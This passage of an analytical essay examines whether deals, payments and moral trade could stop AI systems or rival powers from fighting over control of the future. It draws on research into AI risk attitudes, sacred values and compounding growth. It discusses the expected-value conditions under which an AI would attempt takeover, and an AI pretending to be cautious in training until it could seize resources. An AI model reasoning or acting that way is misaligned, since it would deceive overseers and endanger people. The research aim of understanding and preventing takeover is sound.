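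No payment would be enough if the AI thought humans were less likely to pay it than it was to win. For the same reason, outsiders would find it hard to bribe such a system. It would prefer a 51 per cent chance of $394 from its developer to a 50 per cent chance of getting the universe from a rival.

The ceiling on value is essential here, and logarithmic values don't have one. If a successful takeover were worth 10⁴⁰ dollars and failure left an AI with one dollar, an AI with logarithmic values and an even chance of winning would want a guaranteed 10²⁰ dollars not to try. That is a tiny share of the prize, but more than anyone could pay. Values that make a party willing to split the universe with an equal may therefore not make it cheap to pay.

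The method would still work even if developers missed their intended level of risk aversion by a wide margin. An AI ten thousand times less risk-averse would want $3.94 million, or around $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks a superintelligent system's daily work would easily cover. Too much risk aversion causes a different problem, because an extremely cautious AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than probably earn $394.

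Forethought accepts that payment would not restrain an AI that was almost certain to win. It hopes that less powerful systems, paid to admit their real goals and do safety research, would help people align later ones. Another risk is that an AI that already wanted vast resources would recognise that it was being trained to be cautious, and would pretend to be cautious until it had a real opportunity to get them.

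Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that some AI systems may already want high scores for their own sake, because training rewards them for scoring well. Developers could satisfy that desire at almost no expense by recording a top score for any system they had not caught undermining them. To decide how large the reward should be, they would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward and, say, a 99 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, then adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI was indifferent. A system given that reward, and 90 per cent sure that the rewards would continue, would have no reason to attempt a takeover unless its chance of success was above about 89 per cent.

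However, an AI may refuse to reveal what it wants. When Redwood Research tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having preferences. It reluctantly chose a donation to charity in one of two trials and rejected both options in the other. Redwood Research also warns that a system might have some desires that are easy to satisfy and others that are ambitious. If the easily satisfied desires drove 90 per cent of its behaviour and a desire for power drove the rest, satisfying the former could leave the desire for power to drive its behaviour, though the system would still have its payments to lose.

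### Does one insatiable desire spoil the rest?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods, think such leftover desires are almost inevitable. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves*, from If Anyone Builds It, they point out that people want only so much oxygen but would keep improving the world as long as it was easy. Likewise, an AI with many complicated goals would have a use for all the resources in the universe if even one of those goals could never be fully satisfied.

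For example, an agent might value x units of resources at min(x, 100)/100 + 0.00001x. The first term reaches its maximum of 1 at 100 units. The second keeps growing, so each unit beyond 100 still adds value, but only about a thousandth as much as each earlier unit. If the agent loses a fight, it is left with nothing.

For a prize of 10,000 units, winning is worth 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 and a guaranteed half is worth 1 + 0.05 = 1.05, so the agent fights only if its chance of winning is above 1.05 ÷ 1.1, or about 95 per cent. For a prize of a trillion units, the second term makes up almost all of the value. Winning is worth 10,000,001 and a guaranteed half is worth 5,000,001, so the agent fights even if its chance of winning is just over 50 per cent.

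| Prize in units | Chance of winning above which the agent rejects half | Chance above which it rejects a payment of 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95.5% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 75% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 54.5% | 9% |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | Just over 50% | One in ten million |

Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right about cosmic prizes, if the leftover desire is linear. With around 10²² stars within reach, this agent would keep refusing to gamble a guaranteed half for the whole, at up to a 95 per cent chance of winning, only if each extra star were worth no more than about 10⁻²³ of everything else it wanted. The problem is far worse for small payments than for an even split. An agent with even the smallest linear desire might still share with an equal, because fighting destroys resources. If a fight would destroy a fifth of the trillion units, the agent would accept half as long as its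 chance of winning was no more than 62.5 per cent, just as the linear powers did. But it would rebel against an employer paying it 100 units if it had even a tiny chance of success.

A desire can be impossible to satisfy fully without being linear, so an AI might always want more resources but risk very little to get them. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI whose only goal is to paint one car red. It could always use more resources to check the colour and defend the car. But suppose that half the universe would make it 99.99 per cent sure that the car would stay red, and the whole universe would make it 99.9999 per cent sure. If losing a fight meant losing the car, the AI would fight rather than accept half only if its chance of winning was above 99.99 per cent.

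Fear of disaster is a more serious reason to fight, because a party might see taking control as the safest course. Forethought argues that payment also reduces the harm from disasters. In its example, an AI faces a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that a successful takeover would prevent. Rebelling with even odds cuts that chance to 10 per cent. Cooperating leaves it at 20 per cent, but in 51 per cent of those cases the AI will have been paid and can offset some of the damage, so the chance of a catastrophe with no payment is 9.8 per cent. The AI therefore narrowly prefers to cooperate. A slightly lower chance of payment would reverse that preference, so this is a weak defence unless the AI trusts humans more than it trusts its own ability to win.

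When victory is certain, these distinctions stop mattering, since even a weak desire for more is a reason to take everything. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a comparison with chimpanzees, which are endangered even though many people care about them, because people also want land and wood and can take the chimpanzees' territory without giving up their own. They add that an AI needing only a few solar systems would still start on Earth, and might regard humans as a threat because they could build a rival to it. Since Forethought also expects payment to fail against an AI that is sure of winning, the disagreement is mostly about earlier systems. The attitude of AI systems to risk could matter a great deal if there is a period when they are powerful enough to be useful but unsure of winning, but it will matter little if they go from weak to unbeatable very quickly.

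Forethought's proposal at least addresses the leftover desire directly. Forethought would train AI systems using real resources, such as money and computing power, rather than points that developers control, because a system could be cautious about points and still want unlimited paperclips. It argues that a rational, well-informed AI that wanted unlimited paperclips would never be consistently cautious with resources, so training that produced real caution would have to change that desire too. This argument depends on the caution lasting when the stakes rise from a few dollars to the whole world.

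### How current models treat risk

Experiments on language models give some idea of the attitudes to risk that training now produces. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models choices between a sure amount and a 50/50 gamble. In one test, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average, and the average ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table shows the fraction of the average that each model would give up for certainty, alongside the fractions that two of the value functions above would give.

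| Model or value function | Average of $10 | Average of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | About 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B | Under 4% | Under 4% |
| Logarithmic values | 13% | 13% |
| Forethought's recommended values | 1% | 50% |

At $10 million, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose roughly as a party with logarithmic values would. If they treated larger stakes the same way, they would prefer half of a cosmic prize to an even chance of all or nothing. None of the models was nearly cautious enough to be cheap to pay. An AI with Forethought's recommended values would accept about $5,000,069 in place of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million, while Opus 5 wanted about $8.5 million.

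On questions that weren't about money, most of the newer models chose the option with the higher average payoff. GPT-4.1 valued an even chance of 20 tokens at 7.57 tokens, and GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.49, which was as close to risk-neutral as the test could measure. Mikaelson and colleagues found that older models could also work out the average but more often chose against it because of details of the situation. A system that treated galaxies the way the newer models treat tokens would be a resource-linear party.

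The tests closest to AI conflict offered models resources and freedom of their own. When models were told that their tokens would determine how many extra processor cores they received, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 became more cautious, while GPT-5.6 did not change. In another scenario, Opus 5 chose between a guaranteed right to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review and a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10. It took the guaranteed 14, explaining that it did not value making decisions independently for its own sake. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were offered a guaranteed 34 or the same gamble. They calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and took it.

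Opus 5's explanation shows why these results are hard to interpret: the experiment cannot show whether a model refuses a gamble because it dislikes risk or because it has little use for what the gamble offers. This may not matter for deals, since either reason would make a modest offer attractive. A more important limitation is that the choices were hypothetical and all the gambles had even odds, so they provide little evidence of how a model would treat a small chance of an enormous gain. Opus 5's answers also changed with the wording. Mikaelson and colleagues call it the most stable of four leading models, but by their own measurements its answers varied the most. They left its successor, Opus 5.5, out of the analysis because it refused to answer so many of the questions. It declined to answer the question about independent decisions 89 per cent of the time when the gamble came first and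 1 per cent of the time when the sure option did.

Buchanan and Foster (2026) found more caution in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They estimated the risk attitudes of twelve models from the probabilities that the models assigned to each answer in an investment task, and all twelve were risk-averse. The investment setting may explain this, because models are trained on a great deal of advice about investing prudently, and choosing an investment was also the scenario in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash became strongly cautious. Buchanan and Foster also found that the models' preferences changed between versions of the prompt in ways that a consistent set of values would not allow.

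Training affects these attitudes. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that tuning them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. Developers can also train for caution deliberately. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small model to be cautious with low-stakes gambles and tested it on astronomically large ones. The caution carried over substantially but imperfectly, according to a Forethought report co-written by Thornley, who also worked on the study. These were questions about imaginary money, and nobody can safely test how a model behaves when it has a real chance of seizing power.

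Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, described the desired character to models instead of showing them worked examples. They wrote statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and trained four models of 9 to 31 billion parameters to behave as if they were always given those statements. One test question offered a choice between an 86 per cent chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78 per cent chance of gaining $890,000, with a loss of $70,000 if either gamble failed. An AI with Forethought's recommended values should choose the first, which gives up about $665,000 on average to reduce the chance of the loss from 22 to 14 per cent.

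The two Gemma models learned this much better than the two Qwen models, and their caution extended to choices about hours of processor time. But all four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, which Dhoot and colleagues had not intended. The largest Gemma model became too cautious, refusing favourable gambles in every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

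## Can side payments and moral trade settle what a split cannot?

If two heirs inherit a house, one can keep it and pay the other, so they don't have to share it or toss a coin. A side payment, which is something of value other than the stake, can also prevent a war. In the running example, war is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B. If A takes the whole prize, B will accept any side payment worth more than 0.32, and A will offer up to 0.52. The bargaining range is 0.20 wide, the same as if they could divide the prize.

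A side payment can also be easier to enforce than a lottery. If A paid everything at once, B could take the payment and attack anyway, since attacking would still be worth 0.32. If A instead pays in instalments worth 0.42 in total, B would lose the remaining instalments by attacking. If A stopped paying, B would go to war, and A would expect 0.48 instead of the 0.58 it gets from the deal. Neither gains by breaking the deal while the balance of power stays the same. But if owning the prize makes A much stronger, A can stop paying as soon as B is too weak to fight.

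Parties can also compensate each other with concessions on other matters, a practice political scientists call issue linkage. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the example of an independent senator who holds the balance of power and votes for several government bills in return for the one policy she cares about most.

Ord also explains why a payment usually works better than a lottery. Suppose two people could achieve more by working together, but each prefers their own project. Working alone is worth 10 to each, and working together is worth 16 to the one whose project they choose and 8 to the other. A coin toss is therefore worth 12 to each. But they could choose the first person's project and have that person redirect some charitable donations to the second person's favourite charity. If the first person values the redirected money at 2 and the second values it at 6, both end up with 14.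 The payment works better because the second person gains more from the redirected money than the first loses, whereas a coin toss only decides whose project they choose.

### What could compensate a party for giving up the future?

When France sold Louisiana, it could spend the money elsewhere. A party that gives up control of the whole future has nowhere else to spend a payment, so the payment has to come before the handover or out of the prize itself. As the previous section showed, a small part of the prize is enough for a party with resource-satiable values. A party with resource-linear values needs as much value as it could expect from fighting, and it can get more than that only if the parties want different things or fighting is destructive.

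Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, lists differences that could make such trades possible. Some groups might want star systems with rocky, habitable planets, while others want to preserve especially beautiful parts of space. Some might care particularly about our own solar system, or about benefits to people alive today, while others do not mind where or when they receive resources. Some might also be more willing than others to accept a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled.

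In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a contest between faction A, which wants to run simulations of happy lives, and faction B, which wants to make paperclips. A mostly needs stars, for energy, and B mostly needs planets, for iron and carbon. Suppose there are 100 stars and 100 planets. A values each star at 3 and each planet at 1, and B values each planet at 3 and each star at 1. Both have linear values and are equally likely to win a war, which would destroy nothing.

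| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| War, on average | 200 | 200 |
| Each takes half the stars and half the planets | 200 | 200 |
| A takes the stars and B takes the planets | 300 | 300 |

An even split is worth no more than war to either side, but the trade is worth 50 per cent more to both. A weak party can gain even more in proportion. If A had only a 10 per cent chance of winning, war would be worth 40 to A and 360 to B. B would accept all the planets and slightly more than 60 stars, leaving A with almost 40 stars, worth nearly 120 to A. B would probably bargain for some of that gain. As Tomasik admits, such compromises favour the powerful, and each side's share has little to do with fairness.

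### Trading over right and wrong

Tomasik's factions are practising what Ord calls moral trade, in which parties with different moral views make an exchange that each judges an improvement. In one of Ord's examples, Victoria is a vegetarian for the sake of animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to the poor but eats meat. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more important.

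Moral trade is possible even between opponents. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Since the donations would roughly cancel out, both would rather the full $2,000 went to Oxfam. Even if each believes their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each thinks the two donations together are worth only $500 to their own cause. They should still agree to the trade if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign. Two powers that arm against each other are in a similar position, because each pays for weapons whose main effect is to offset the other's.

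Moral trade is still rare. In 2012 a website called Repledge planned to match donations to the two main American parties and send the matched money to charity. The Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on whether this was legal, and the site closed before making any trades. Tomasik suggests other reasons why opponents seldom make such trades. Each side may overrate its own campaign, and people may donate partly to show which side they are on.

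Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul has stopped eating meat, which she could check or secure with a bond. She also has to trust that he would not have stopped anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust, and a contract can't guarantee it because nobody can inspect what would have happened. The same problem would arise if a power demanded payment for giving up a project it had never intended to carry out.

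### When both sides want the same resources

Trade does less for parties with linear values that want exactly the same resources. In another of Tomasik's examples, the only thing a paperclip maker and a rival staple maker gain by agreeing is what a fight would have destroyed.

Two groups with different aims could gain more by finding a way to serve both at once. If one wanted staples and the other paperclips, they could make a staple with room for a paperclip inside. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a hybrid good. Similarly, if one group valued only bliss and another only wisdom, they might create a society of people who were both blissful and wise. Suppose each group owns one galaxy and a shared design achieves 80 per cent of what each wants. Using that design in both galaxies gives each group the equivalent of 1.6 galaxies instead of one. But a design that achieved less than half of what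 each wanted would leave both worse off than keeping their galaxies separate.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many pairs of linear values have good hybrids, because the arrangement that produces the most bliss per star is probably very specific and leaves little room for anything else. Similar values can make trade harder. Two groups that both want to fill space with worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer a group that cares about nature.

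### A good that everyone values a little

With two equally strong parties, trades like these can at most double what each gets from its own half. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes an arrangement that could multiply what each party gets by a thousand. Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they could fill with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations at 1,000 and a galaxy of the shared good at 1.

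If they act separately, they all choose simulations and get 1,000 each. If they all choose the shared good, they each get 1,000,000, because everyone values all million galaxies of it. That is a thousand times better by their own values, even though they care a thousand times more about themselves. Forethought calls this kind of shared good a moral public good, because people value its existence even if they never use it. Such a good also weakens the motive to fight over ownership, since a galaxy full of something A values is worth the same to A whoever owns it.

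The gain equals the number of participants divided by how many times more each values the private good than the shared one. In the example, a million participants each value the private good a thousand times more, so the gain is a thousandfold. Two rival rulers would gain only if each valued the shared good more than half as much as the private one. The idea is therefore of little use in a standoff between two powers, and of much more use in a world where many people have a say.

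In Forethought's model of a $100 trillion economy, people value the private good five billion times as much as the shared one. A single ruler would spend nothing on the shared good, and neither would ten billion people acting separately. If the ten billion could coordinate, they would spend $99 trillion on it and the rest on their basic needs.

Coordination is difficult because each person does best by keeping their own galaxy for simulations while everyone else contributes theirs. That person would get 999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999, which is 999 more than they would get by contributing too. If everyone reasons this way, nobody contributes.

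One possible solution is an assurance contract, which binds those who sign only if enough others sign too. If it requires all million signatures, one stubborn person can block it. If it requires only 900,000, people have a reason to leave the signing to others. Suppose someone thinks the number of other signatories is equally likely to be anything from 800,000 to a million. Their signature has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of being decisive, which would gain them 899,000, so signing brings an average benefit of about 4.5. But there is an even chance that the contract will succeed without them, in which case signing leaves them 999 worse off. That is an average loss of about 500, far more than the benefit, so they refuse to sign.

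Forethought looked at several other voluntary schemes and found similar weaknesses. Advanced technology might add another, because people who expected to be offered such a contract could edit their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to pay. Forethought prefers a government that can tax people for shared goods they vote for, combined with a wide distribution of power. Rivals who cannot agree on who should rule would have to settle that before they could use this solution.

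Forethought also suggests a much more speculative solution that doesn't need a government. If the universe contains huge numbers of beings who reason alike, one who chooses the shared good has evidence that the others will too. This could persuade even a world dictator to fund the shared good, but only if the dictator accepted a disputed theory of rational choice and believed that many such beings exist.

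The argument also assumes that people respond to a better bargain, which they may not. Forethought notes that donors today seldom give more when they learn that a charity is exceptionally effective. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. People may also prefer to bargain within a smaller group. A nationalist who valued benefits to the nation a hundred times as much as the universal good would do ten times better by cooperating with a billion compatriots than with all ten billion people.

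### Objecting to what the other side does with its share

Most of these trades assume that each side is at worst indifferent to how the other uses its resources. Suppose instead that A and B are fighting over 100 galaxies, and each regards the other's use of them as a catastrophe. Each values a galaxy it controls at 1 and a galaxy the other controls at −2. An even split is then worth 50 − 100 = −50 to each.

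Both sides would rather fight a war at even odds that destroys a fifth of the galaxies than accept an even split. War gives each side an even chance of 80 or −160, which averages −40, while an even split is worth −50 to each. No other division can be as good as war for both sides, because their values for any division add up to −100, while their values for war add up to −80. The stake is indivisible even though the territory can be divided, because each side also wants the other to have none.

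If A values each of B's galaxies at −c and B values each of A's at −k, some division is better than war for both only if c × k is less than 1. If only A objects to the other's galaxies, such a division always exists, but A needs a larger share. With c = 2 and an indifferent B, A would need at least 54 of the 100 galaxies to prefer peace, and B would let A have up to 60.

When no division works, the two sides can still settle the dispute by limiting what both may do. In the example, both would rather leave all 100 galaxies empty, which is worth 0 to each, than fight. They can do better still if each can give up what the other finds intolerable without losing much. If each loses a tenth of the value it gets from its own galaxies, an even split with those limits is worth 45 to each.

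Tomasik's main example is a deal of this kind. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild nature, including the suffering in it, and animal welfarists want to end that suffering even if it means eliminating most habitats. Each side values total victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so a fight at even odds is worth 50 to each. But the ecologists may care more about the variety of species and about large animals than about the number of insects. The two sides could remove the animals the ecologists care about least and keep examples of everything, perhaps with some lifelike robots. Tomasik guesses that this deal might be worth about 60 to each. If the ecologists were four times as likely to win, a standard bargaining formula would give them 88 instead of the 80 they could expect from a fight, and the welfarists 34 instead of 20.

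These deals work only if the feature one side objects to can be removed without losing what the other side values. Tomasik mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was glad to have real predators in the woods near his home and would have been less satisfied with robots. For someone who values wild nature because it is real, a painless imitation is no substitute. If every gain for one party is an equal loss for the other, no deal about the prize can benefit both, though they might still avoid war because of the other things it would destroy. A deal also fails if A considers even one instance of the practice intolerable and B will not give it up completely.

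Limits on use are also harder to check than borders. Tomasik calculates that delegates from across our supercluster of galaxies would need 110 million years to travel to a meeting at its centre and send the decisions back. A faction could also destroy any inspectors sent to watch it. He therefore suggests that rivals either mix their supporters within each galaxy, or agree on a compromise design before the first ships leave and send it everywhere. The second option requires the ships' AI systems to keep the same goals for billions of years, which he thinks would be very hard.

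### How threats could cancel the gains

Paying a party to stop doing harm may give it a reason to start. Suppose A and B each hold 50 galaxies, and only A objects to what the other does. B's most efficient way of computing causes suffering, so A values each of B's galaxies at −2, compared with 1 for each of its own. With a painless method, B would get 95 per cent as much value from each galaxy. B would switch in return for three galaxies, since 0.95 × 53 is slightly more than 50. But A would rather give up all 50 of its galaxies than let the suffering continue, so B could demand far more than three. B could also demand payment even if it had planned to use the painless method anyway.

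Ord recognised that someone who thought animals did not matter might start eating meat in the hope that others would pay him to stop. He did not expect such behaviour to make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers did more harm than good. This is a reasonable answer when someone is merely waiting for an offer, but it doesn't protect against someone who has credibly threatened to cause harm unless he is paid.

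Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that threats could cancel the gains from moral trade. In their example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Both sides of an ordinary trade are glad to have met, but Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he complies.

A few carried-out threats could outweigh a great deal of good. If parties used 1 per cent of resources to carry out threats and the other 99 per cent well, and each unit used for threats did a hundred times as much harm as a well-used unit did good, the total value would be 99 − 100 = −1. Moorhouse and MacAskill still expect a mostly great future if value has an upper limit and bad things do not count much more heavily than good ones. On most of the other moral views they consider, threats make such a future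 unlikely or uncertain. Even if nobody carried out a threat, the people with the best values might lose most of their resources to extortion, since they would probably be less willing to make threats themselves.

Forethought points out that a group that can coordinate to fund something all its members want may also be easier to threaten with something they all dislike. It doesn't expect this risk to outweigh the benefits for most people, but the risk could do so for those who care mainly about preventing suffering. A law against threats would help, though Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that all parties would accept one or that it would last. Their conclusions are tentative because little has been published about threats, partly for fear of encouraging them, and because they haven't studied the subject closely themselves.

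### Experiments on sacred values

Every party discussed so far has been willing to consider a price. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested what happens when people regard the stake as sacred. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The researchers classed 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and roughly 80 per cent of the refugees as moral absolutists, because they rejected a compromise however much it would benefit their own people.

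Each person responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. The first required a painful concession in return for peace. The second added a material benefit, and the third added a concession by the other side on something it held sacred.

| Group | Concession asked of them | Material benefit | Symbolic concession by the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Give up 99% of the West Bank | $1 billion a year for 100 years from the United States | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
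| Refugees | Give up the right to return to homes in Israel | $1 billion a year for 100 years from the United States and the European Union | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year per family for ten years from Israel | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

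The material benefit reduced opposition among people who opposed the concession but weren't absolutists, as bargaining theory would predict. Among absolutists, it increased anger and support for violent resistance, even when the added benefit offered to settlers was a life free of war and terrorism.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They roughly halved the odds of intense anger or disgust among students and cut the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by about three-quarters. The concessions were designed to add nothing material. The settlers' deal, for example, already said Israel would not take in any refugees. The concessions also did not make people more confident that the deal would work, so greater confidence cannot explain why opposition fell.

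Someone can be less angry about a deal and still reject it, and none of these people had to decide on a real treaty. But some leaders spoke in similar terms. Ginges and colleagues quote Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, who said in 2006, "let Israel apologize for our tragedy in 1948, and then we can talk".

Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, ran a similar test online with 1,997 Iranians. The basic deal required both Iran and Israel to give up their nuclear programmes. One version added $40 billion for Iran, and another threatened sanctions if Iran refused. Of the 1,418 people asked about nuclear energy, 14 per cent said Iran should not stop its programme however great the benefits. Among these people, adding money or sanctions lowered approval of the deal and increased how much anger they expected from other Iranians. The result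 held after controlling for suspicion that the deal was a trick.

The other 579 people answered the same questions about nuclear weapons. Only 75 of them (13 per cent) held the absolute view, and money and sanctions did not make those 75 more hostile. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that the backlash was specific to nuclear energy, which Iran's government had presented as a matter of sovereignty and religious duty. That conclusion is shaky, because the group of 75 is small and a direct comparison of the two experiments found no statistically significant difference in the backlash. The sample was also 83 per cent male and unusually well educated.

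The finding that a better offer can increase opposition has appeared in several groups and on several issues, including one that had become sacred only recently. But the two studies share several researchers, and both measured reactions to imaginary deals. *What Sustains Wars*, a review, goes further and argues that business-like negotiation would probably fail in intractable conflicts. The 2007 results are more encouraging, since they suggest that people will sometimes give up one sacred thing in return for another. Ord's suggestion of a virtual currency that people could exchange only for moral services fits this pattern, since nobody would have to put a cash price on a sacred value.

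### Would AI systems react in the same way?

People may refuse such trades for social reasons that AI systems do not obviously share. Global Brief's *What of Human Nature in the Art of the Deal* (2009) suggests that this attitude evolved to protect relationships, because nobody wants a spouse or an ally who is always weighing them against a better offer. Refusing to compromise also shows loyalty. Elnakouri describes research suggesting that people trust members of their group more when those members refuse to compromise on a value the group considers important.

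AI systems could still acquire the habit in two ways. They learn from human writing, which often expresses outrage at attempts to buy what should not be for sale. Developers, like a prospective spouse, also have reason to want a partner that nobody can bribe, so they may select systems that reject improper offers of any size. A system trained to treat a large bribe as a sign of bad intentions would become more resistant as the offer grew, much as the absolutists did.

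Existing research on models' values gives only indirect evidence about sacred values. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) found that language models consistently put safety ahead of human autonomy and transparency, but when fairness conflicted with privacy, some models expressed no clear preference more than half the time. A consistent ranking doesn't make a value sacred, since a model might always put safety first and still give up a little of it for a large enough benefit. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of base model and its initial training data had a more lasting effect on such trade-offs than the method or feedback developers used later. If that holds for sacred values, developers may find it hard to remove ones that a system has picked up from human writing.

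A more direct test would copy the 2007 experiment. Researchers could ask a model to give up something it treats as non-negotiable, then see whether adding money makes it more or less willing, and whether a matching concession from the other side works better. The results would matter most for systems pursuing their own goals. A system that negotiates for a government has to satisfy the people it represents, and if many of them are absolutists, a large payment could make them angrier even if the system would have accepted it.

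## Is control of the future winner-take-all?

The deals in the previous sections depend on each side being able to keep what it gets. But a side can use computing power, factories and energy to get more of them. A side that accepts 60 per cent today might use its share to take the other 40 per cent later. If that always happened, dividing the future would only delay the moment when one side had all of it.

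### Concessions that make a rival stronger

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states, A and B, that divide territory. The territory each state holds determines its chance of winning a war. Each year, A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or fights for all the territory. A cannot commit to stop asking for more.

Suppose A holds 60 per cent of the territory, both sides value each year 5 per cent less than the one before, and a war would cost B a twentieth of the whole territory's value. If A's chance of winning were fixed at 60 per cent, A would demand another 5 percentage points at once and then stop, because B would fight rather than give up more. If A's chance of winning always equals its share of the territory, A can demand only a quarter of a percentage point each year, but it can continue until B has nothing left, because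 each loss is too small for B to go to war over.

The result depends on how much extra territory adds to a side's strength. A situation is defence-dominant when holding something costs much less than taking it, so that even a small side has a good chance of surviving. Fearon represents this with a chance of winning that rises more slowly than a side's share. His formulas give these results for the example:

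| Rise in A's chance of winning for each extra point of territory | A's chance with 60% of the territory | What happens to the 60/40 division |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | A takes 5 points at once and stops at 65% |
| Half a point | 55% | It stays at 60/40 |
| One point | 60% | A takes a quarter of a point every year until B has nothing |
| Two points | 70% | A takes more each year, and B has nothing within 30 years |

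In the defence-dominant case (half a point for each point), A would even have to give territory back if it started with 80 per cent. In the last two cases one side ends up with everything without a fight, so peace between two rivals is weak evidence that they will keep sharing.

War breaks out when the parties cannot make a small enough concession. Suppose A holds 60 per cent of the territory but has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, which would cost each side the equivalent of 5 per cent of the territory. A can then expect 65 per cent from fighting, so it demands more than it has. But the next piece of land B could give up is a mountain pass that would raise A's chance of winning to 95 per cent. B can expect 25 per cent from fighting now and nothing from fighting after it gives up the pass, so if it cares mostly about the long run, it fights now. Both would prefer a permanent 68 to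 32 split, but A cannot commit to not exploiting the pass. Powell counts this among the commitment problems caused by large and rapid shifts in power.

Fearon found that territory has the same effect when it comes in fixed pieces. However small the pieces are, a sufficiently patient state will fight rather than hand one over to a dissatisfied rival. In that case, rough equality and extreme inequality are both peaceful, while moderate imbalances lead to war.

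Advances in AI might work like the mountain pass. If one more generation of chips would give a country a decisive strategic advantage, its rival could not treat a concession on chips as small. If each generation added only a little to the leader's strength, the two countries could keep making small adjustments without fighting, though the weaker one might still eventually lose everything.

### Two kinds of growth

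A side can also increase its share without demanding anything, by growing faster. Suppose A's economy has a size of 60 and B's a size of 40. If both grow at 5 per cent a year, A will always have 60 per cent of the total. Exponential growth at equal rates preserves any division, but small differences in the rates matter over long periods. If B grew at 5 per cent and A at 4 per cent, B would overtake A in 43 years and have almost 99 per cent of the total after 500.

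If each side's growth rate rises in proportion to its own size, the larger side's relative lead widens even though both follow the same rule. The equation is dx/dt = ax², where x is a side's size and a is a constant. The table assumes that A initially grows at 6 per cent a year and B at 4 per cent.

| Year | A's size | B's size | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
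| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

Under this rule, 1/x falls by the same amount each year for both sides, so the gap between 1/40 and 1/60 stays at 1/120. After 16 years and 8 months, A's fraction reaches zero, which means A's size is infinite, while B's has only tripled to 120. If the two had started at 51 and 49, B would have grown about 25-fold by the time A's size became infinite.

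No real economy can become infinite, so A's final share depends on how long growth keeps accelerating. If both sides stop growing when A has grown tenfold, A will have 86 per cent. If A and B trade freely and copy each other's technology, both growth rates may instead depend on their combined size. Growth would then accelerate just as sharply, but the division would stay at 60/40.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

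Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies this arithmetic to a country that leads in AI. Once AI systems and robots can do all human work, a country can spend its output on building more of them, which raises output further. Growth might then speed up as the economy gets larger, and the leading country could end up with over 99 per cent of world output. It could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth by nearly that much.

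The argument also depends on several other conditions. One is that the leader must produce more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter, but Forethought thinks a lead in AI could raise its share to about 70 per cent, by analogy with Britain's rise in the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

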